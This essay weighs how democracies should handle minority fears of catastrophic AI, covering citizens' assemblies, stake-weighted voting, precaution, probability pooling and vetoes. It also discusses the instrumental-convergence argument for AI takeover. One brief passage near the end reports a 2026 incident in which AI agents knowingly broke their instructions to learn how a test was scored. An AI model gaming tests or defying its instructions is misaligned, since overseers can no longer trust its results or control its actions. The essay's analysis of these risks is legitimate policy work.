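Public testimony is the quickest way for people to be heard, but a committee's chair usually decides who testifies, and nobody has to answer them. US agencies follow a stricter procedure for most regulations. They have to invite written comments from anyone, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant objection. If Congress gave an agency the job of setting AI standards, this procedure would protect both people who found the standards too weak and companies that found them too strict.

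Expert panels can also publish the views of members who disagree. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman threatened to take his name off the official report unless it included his own appendix. Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

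Minority reports seem especially useful for catastrophic risks, because a panel that publishes only what all its members accept will tend to leave out the worst case. In 2007 the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues criticised the UN's climate panel for this, because its numerical estimates of sea-level rise left out the possibility that ice loss would speed up. Minority reports also help sceptics when most of a panel is worried, but only panel members can write them.

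### Forty citizens in Switzerland

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lottery, gives them time with experts and asks them for recommendations. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held one with the University of Geneva in November 2025 and describes it in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. The organisers wrote to these addresses, and 734 people answered a survey, of whom 177 said they wanted to take part and were free for all four days. The organisers drew 40 participants from the 177 by a lottery weighted to balance age, sex, education and political views. But the 177 were only about 2.5% of the people contacted, and the weighting can't correct for whatever made them willing to spend two weekends discussing AI.

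On the first day, participants heard a talk about AI and met two members of parliament. They then questioned more experts, identified eight groups of issues, cut them to five and wrote 20 proposals. The proposals included a federal AI office, a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for human-made work, an independent body to audit ethical compliance and a task force on cybercrime.

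Loss of control was not among the five issues, although 63% of the survey's respondents had been very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. Slightly fewer, 59%, worried about job losses. The assembly's opening message calls for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own, but none of the proposals addresses this.

One explanation is that participants wanted proposals that Switzerland could carry out itself. Another is that they had heard little about the subject. The opening talk, by a professor from the center, covered AI's history, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss initiatives. Participants rated the center's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but it is hard to notice bias that comes from leaving topics out. The center also had an interest in the outcome, since one proposal asked for lasting funding for AI research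 at institutions including its own university. The forum post *world citizen assembly about ai announcement* predicted that AI safety wouldn't come up by default in most assemblies.

A lottery can easily leave out a small minority. If 2% of the population rank catastrophic AI among their main concerns, as in the United States, a random group of 40 has a 45% chance of including none of them. Such a minority needs a place among the expert witnesses because it can't count on having a participant.

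By the end, participants on average viewed AI more favourably. The center describes the proposals as a basis for further reflection, and its report mentions no promise by the Swiss government to respond.

### Getting an answer

Official backing doesn't guarantee influence either. In early 2024 Belgium, which then chaired meetings of EU governments, brought together 60 citizens for three weekends to discuss AI. The Belgian presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), presents nine messages from the panel and urges decision makers to follow them up. But negotiators had already agreed on the EU's AI Act. *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, by Missions Publiques, the consultancy that ran the sessions, describes the messages as a general direction rather than specific measures.

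Petit and Oleart (2026) observed the sessions and argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that such panels lend public approval to policies that big technology companies have already shaped. Part of their evidence is that the results closely matched existing EU investment plans. This is ambiguous, because the citizens may simply have liked the plans. The panel also called AI monopolies a possible danger to democracy and suggested a robot tax, neither of which seems likely to be on the industry's agenda.

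Organisers can also limit an exercise by deciding which answers count. For the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), 1,000 Americans ranked statements about how to make AI safe, and OpenAI agreed to consider the results and respond. The organisers removed some statements because they couldn't act on them, including one that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". A project meant to design tests for AI models understandably had no use for this answer, but people who wanted a ban got less of a voice than they would have had at an open hearing.

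Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, thinks citizens' assemblies suit decisions about values and later reviews of whether institutions acted properly, but not technical diagnosis or live emergencies. On this view, experts would estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and citizens would discuss how large a chance is worth accepting for the expected benefits. Because experts disagree widely about AI, citizens would need to hear the whole range of estimates.

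*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, proposes a global assembly on how fast AI should advance. They compare the AI race to hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, and who settle for a hare only when they stop trusting each other. Independent evaluators would check whether companies were keeping to a slower pace, and the assembly would be a witness that rival governments could trust. However, the comparison assumes that everyone would prefer a slower pace if they trusted the others to keep to it. A government that thinks the danger is negligible may prefer to race even if it trusts its rivals completely.

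National assemblies are closer to happening. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent one in Britain. In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended one on AI and digital technology, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ireland has shown that an assembly can lead to a decision. The assembly its parliament set up in 2016 discussed abortion, a parliamentary committee took up the recommendations, and voters lifted the constitutional ban in a 2018 referendum.

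## Should a feared catastrophe ever outweigh a majority's view?

People who fear catastrophic AI already belong to a majority that supports moderate restrictions, so they don't need to outweigh the majority on those. They conflict with it over stricter measures, such as a long pause or a ban, that most voters or most legislators reject. Giving them extra weight or a veto could stop the majority from getting its way, so doing either needs a much better justification than listening to them does.

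### Power in proportion to stakes

One possible justification is that people with more to lose should have more power. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose giving each person power in proportion to their stake in a decision. A person's stake is how much the options affect their interests, and strong feelings alone don't create one.

Suppose 100 residents vote on a factory. Sixty would gain one unit of wellbeing each, and the other forty would lose three units each from its fumes. With equal votes, the factory wins 60–40 and the town is worse off by 60 units. If votes count in proportion to stakes, the factory loses 120–60. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that proportional voting always picks the option with the higher total wellbeing if people vote for their own interests. They also argue that equal power can be disrespectful, because it lets people who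 are barely affected rule over people who are deeply affected.

In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) defend a similar rule. They imagine three people facing three decisions, each of which matters enormously to one person and slightly to the other two. With equal votes, each person can lose 2–1 on the decision that matters most to them, whereas weighted votes let each person win it. Angell and Huseby argue that rich people would not necessarily get more votes just because they own more, since a site central to a poor community's way of life can matter more than a billionaire's investment.

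Weighting votes by stakes would give almost no extra power to people who fear AI, since the sceptics' lives are at stake too. The two sides disagree about the probability of catastrophe, which doesn't give either a greater stake. When stakes are roughly equal, Brighouse and Fleurbaey want equal votes. They don't give experts extra votes either, though experts may gain influence by persuading voters with good reasons. Strong feelings can still swing an ordinary election, but they don't entitle anyone to an extra vote.

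Where people's stakes in AI differ, the rule would shift power in ways few campaigners have in mind. It would give more power to young people, who have more years to lose in a catastrophe, and to people dying of diseases that AI might cure, who have more to gain from faster development. Americans make up about 4% of the people whose lives are at risk, so most of the power over American AI companies would go to foreigners. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would probably accept this, since they think their principle calls for some kind of world government.

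### Precaution and irreversible mistakes

A different argument is that some mistakes are permanent. A government can lift a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, but nobody can reverse extinction. On this view, even a majority that thinks a catastrophe unlikely should accept a pause until it knows more.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that governments would have to halt development before anyone trains a dangerous AI system, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. It adds that waiting would make a halt harder to enforce, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two thirds each year. At that rate, after three years a developer would need only a twenty-seventh of the computing, and inspectors would have to find much smaller sites.

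The general idea behind giving a feared catastrophe such weight is the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that might be serious or irreversible. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration, which came out of a meeting of environmentalists, contains a strong version that puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one motive for such principles is that officials have often ignored early warnings and let avoidable damage happen.

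Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the principle's strong version "leads in no direction at all", because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. Anyone who demands proof that AI is safe before companies build it could equally demand proof that a ban is safe before Congress passes one. Sunstein thinks people overlook this partly because losses feel worse than missed gains and some dangers come to mind much more easily than others. His objection seems right about the strong version, but it doesn't defeat the weak one. Sunstein agrees that it can be sensible to pay for protection against a small chance of disaster, much as people buy insurance.

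The deaths that a delay causes are permanent too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then increases life expectancy if the chance of survival times 1,400 is more than 40, which means the risk of everyone dying must be below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

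In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the position "abhorrent". A reply in the forum discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* says that the analysis covers only the interests of people alive today and doesn't claim that this is the right moral view. Even on that view, the 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't cover a temporary pause. If superintelligence would have prevented every death, a one-year delay would lead to about 62 million deaths. That is about 0.8% of the people alive, so the pause would save lives overall if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. In Bostrom's own models, it is best to wait, usually for less than ten years, when the initial risk is high and safety work is making progress.

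A lot therefore depends on what researchers learn during a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that stops for a while and then continues along the same path. Its existing systems still pose some danger during the pause, but safety research reduces it. Suppose research cuts the danger at a rate of 10% a month. A twelve-month pause then adds as much exposure as seven months at the original level, but afterwards the developer faces about 30% of the danger it otherwise would have at every later stage. If the research achieves nothing, the pause adds twelve months of exposure and has no benefit.

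Some people favour the "maximin" rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) considers it a terrible rule for regulation in general but an attractive one under certain conditions, such as when the worst case is very bad and not improbable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner had earlier proposed limiting it to cases where nobody can estimate the probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about what they give up to avoid it. AI arguably meets the first two conditions. A ban clearly fails the third, because people care a lot about the cures and economic growth they would give up. Requiring disclosure gives up very little, so maximin supports disclosure rules much better than bans.

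### People not yet born

Future people can't vote, and there could be a lot of them. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that the stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support 10^23 people at a time, so each second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom still concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million years. For someone who wants as many good lives as possible, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of over 10 million years.

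But a delay could also hurt future people by leaving humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. Suppose wars and pandemics have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and a safe superintelligence would remove that danger. A 20-year delay would add about two percentage points of risk, so it would help future people only if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that. Bostrom's 2026 paper cites an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner that faster growth could improve humanity's long-run chances by shortening the period in which people can build doomsday technology but aren't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection.

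Both sides can claim to speak for future people, and it's hard to see why either should get extra votes on their behalf. Philosophers also disagree about whether someone who never exists has lost anything. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let the whole electorate represent future people, since most voters have children or care about what comes after them. Wales has tried a more modest arrangement than extra votes, a Future Generations Commissioner who can review what public bodies do and recommend changes but can't block a decision.

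### Tiny chances of vast harm

Counting future people also gives tiny risks enormous weight. If 10^23 lives are at stake, a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing them amounts to 100 billion expected deaths, more than twelve times the number of people now alive. A government that reasoned this way would neglect every ordinary problem. It still wouldn't know whether to restrict AI, because a restriction could also have a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing extinction, for example by delaying a vaccine against some future plague, and nobody can say which of two such tiny chances is larger.

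One solution is to ignore any chance of catastrophe below a certain threshold. In the eighteenth century the French naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Any such threshold is arbitrary, and applying it to one project at a time can be dangerous. If a thousand projects each carry a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe, each falls below Buffon's threshold, but together they carry a chance of about 1%. To avoid this, a government would have to apply the threshold to AI development as a whole.

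Most arguments about AI don't depend on chances this small. Evan Hubinger's estimate was above 10%, and even 0.1% is ten times Buffon's threshold. The problem is serious for campaigners who say a ban would be justified even if the chance were one in a billion, and they would do better to drop that claim.

### Whose probability should count?

If the two sides have equal stakes but disagree about the probability of a catastrophe, a government could try to combine their estimates. For example, a restriction might harm each member of a 100-person community by 1 unit, while a catastrophe would harm each by 100 units. If the restriction removes the danger completely, it does more good than harm whenever the risk is above 1%. Ten members put the risk at 10%, and the other ninety put it at 0.1%.

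The simplest method is to average all 100 estimates. This gives 1.09%, so the expected loss is 109 units and the community should restrict.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so 10% is 1 to 9 and 0.1% is 1 to 999. Multiplying all 100 people's odds together and taking the hundredth root gives about 1 to 624, or 0.16%. The expected loss is then only 16 units, so the community shouldn't restrict.

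Taking the average gives the same result here as weighting each vote by what the voter believes is at stake. Each of the 10 worried people expects to lose 10 units from the catastrophe and 1 from the restriction, so each of their votes has a weight of 9. Each of the other 90 people expects to lose 0.1 from the catastrophe and 1 from the restriction, so each of their votes has a weight of 0.9. The restriction wins by 90 to 81, and this margin of 9 equals the difference between the total expected losses from the catastrophe (109) and from the restriction (100). People who fear AI could therefore get the extra weight that Brighouse and Fleurbaey deny them if a government measured stakes by people's own beliefs, but then anyone could gain power by claiming to be more afraid.

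Both methods have respectable arguments behind them. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and has no idea which to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the answer is the average, 5.5%, while the geometric method gives about 3.2%. Averaging also gives each person the same direct say. Dietrich and List conclude in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that averaging can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way to find the truth, while geometric methods may be justified as a way to find the truth.

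Part of the reason is how each method handles new evidence. Suppose the community learns of an incident that is ten times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't, so everyone should multiply their odds by ten. Updating first and then averaging gives 6.2%, while averaging first and then updating gives 9.9%. The geometric method gives 1.6% in either order, which would now favour the restriction. *Support for geometric pooling* also reports that if people started from the same beliefs, averaging generally can't match the conclusion of someone who treats the others' opinions as evidence.

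Careless answers also distort an average. Someone who means 0.1% can easily answer much too high by mistake, but not much too low. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that random errors tend to push an average towards 50%, which for a rare event means upwards. The median, the middle estimate when all are put in order, doesn't have this problem.

Exaggeration does more damage than carelessness. The table shows what happens when a few people name an extreme figure:

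| Estimates | Plain average | Geometric mean of the odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people say 10%, 90 say 0.1% | 1.09% | 0.16% | 0.1% |
| 1 person says 99%, 99 say 0.1% | 1.09% | 0.11% | 0.1% |
| 10 people say one in a trillion, 90 say 10% | 9% | 0.87% | 10% |

With the plain average, a single person who says 99% can get the restriction adopted against the judgment of the other 99. Some people do give estimates this extreme. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, report that Eliezer Yudkowsky has put humanity's chance of survival at 0%, and they argue that extreme rhetoric can lead to rules that cancel beneficial innovation. With the geometric method, a few sceptics can block a restriction instead. In the last row, ten people who say one in a trillion block one that the other ninety have good reason to want, and someone who says exactly zero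 overrides everybody who isn't certain of the opposite. The median prevents both problems, but only because it doesn't reflect how worried the minority is.

It's hard to penalize people for exaggerating the risk of extinction. Nobody could collect on a correct bet that humanity would die out, and another year of survival doesn't prove that an estimate of 10% was too high. A government could instead ask people to forecast nearer events, such as how often AI agents will escape from tests, and give more weight to the views of those who do well. This would help somewhat, though skill at forecasting small incidents may be weak evidence of good judgment about extinction.

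The example also favours restrictions by assuming that they work well. If the restriction removed only a fifth of the danger, the probability of catastrophe would have to exceed 5% to justify it, and neither method would support it in the original case.

### How strong do the arguments have to be?

Combining estimates is pointless if they have no good basis. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that the level of political concern about extinction from AI, as shown by the Bletchley Park summit and California's SB 1047, needs "a correspondingly strong argument". Thorstad thinks one of the leading arguments isn't strong enough.

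According to that argument, an application of instrumental convergence, power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals would seek it, to the point of permanently taking control from humanity. Thorstad objects that people can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. The argument therefore has to show that AI systems would care so little about people that they'd disempower humanity to gain power.

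Thorstad thinks the known cases of AI systems pursuing the wrong goal fall far short of this. In one, a simple agent meant to keep tomatoes watered learned to put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see any dry ones. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons.

Thorstad is also unconvinced by a mathematical version of the argument. Alex Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that if you shuffle the values an agent places on different outcomes, most of the resulting sets of values favour keeping its options open over being shut down. But Thorstad points out that these sets of values aren't equally likely. There are many more ways to harm an old woman than to help her across the street, yet it isn't just luck that most people would rather help her.

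These are good objections to the claim that the argument proves doom, but they don't show that AI is safe. Someone could accept everything Thorstad says and still put the risk at 2%, and in the example above a restriction that removes the danger is worthwhile at any risk over 1%. How strong the argument needs to be should also depend on the cost of the measure. A disclosure rule that cost 1 unit and removed only a twentieth of the danger would be worthwhile at any risk over 0.2%. Thorstad's demand is therefore much more reasonable for a ban than for disclosure. It also has little bearing on the fear that people will misuse AI to make weapons, since that doesn't require AI to have goals of its own.

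The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is evidence for both sides. The agents knowingly broke their instructions, so a model that gives the right moral answer in a conversation may still act differently when it has a task to finish. But the agents were trying to find out how a test was scored, which is very far from trying to rule humanity.

### Who should be able to block what?

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock offered a way to think about vetoes in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). When a group decision requires more people to agree, people suffer less harm from being overruled, but reaching agreement takes more time and bargaining. The best rule minimizes the combined burden, and there is no special reason why it should be a simple majority. The numbers in the table are made up, and they treat being overruled on a grave matter as ten times as harmful as being overruled on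 an ordinary one.

| Share that has to agree | Cost of reaching agreement | Cost of being overruled (ordinary / grave) | Total (ordinary / grave) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 10 | 30 / 300 | 40 / 310 |
| 67% | 15 | 18 / 180 | 33 / 195 |
| 90% | 45 | 5 / 50 | 50 / 95 |

Of these rules, two thirds is best for the ordinary matter and 90% for the grave one. This seems to support giving people who fear extinction a power to block, since nothing is graver. Requiring everyone to agree would give each person a veto, so nobody would ever be overruled, but it would also put the group's ability to do anything at risk, as Guerrero notes in *Power Inversion Democracy*. For more than a century, any single member of the Polish–Lithuanian parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign governments found it easy to bribe one member, and AI companies could presumably afford to do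 the same.

A more basic difficulty is that a veto favours the default. The political theorist Brian Barry imagined five people in a railway compartment with no sign saying whether they may smoke. If any change needs everyone's consent, one person can preserve the default, whether that is a smoker keeping smoking allowed or a non-smoker keeping it banned.

Since American developers mostly don't need permission, a veto over new restrictions protects them, their investors and patients who hope for faster cures. A veto over development, such as a rule that nobody may train a very powerful model without approval, protects people who fear a catastrophe. Both groups are minorities with a lot to lose, and a government can't fully protect both, so appealing to "minority rights" doesn't help to choose between them. Buchanan and Tullock's costs can't settle it either unless they include the harm from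 blocking laws, because someone who dies in a catastrophe that a law would have prevented is no better off than someone a majority overruled.

Because extinction is permanent, there is some reason to let a minority veto AI development, at least the few steps that could plausibly lead to extinction. But a minority that was certain of doom would use its veto every time, which would amount to a ban that the majority never chose. A power to delay avoids this problem. The British House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year but can't stop the Commons from eventually passing them. Similarly, if a third of an expert panel thought a planned training run too dangerous, the developer could have to wait six months while outsiders studied the risk, and then elected officials would decide.

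A six-month delay is a serious setback when competitors abroad keep working, so a legislature might allow only one delay per model. The panel's membership would matter even more, because a president could fill it with people who would delay every model or none, depending on whether the president expects doom or thinks the danger is a hoax.
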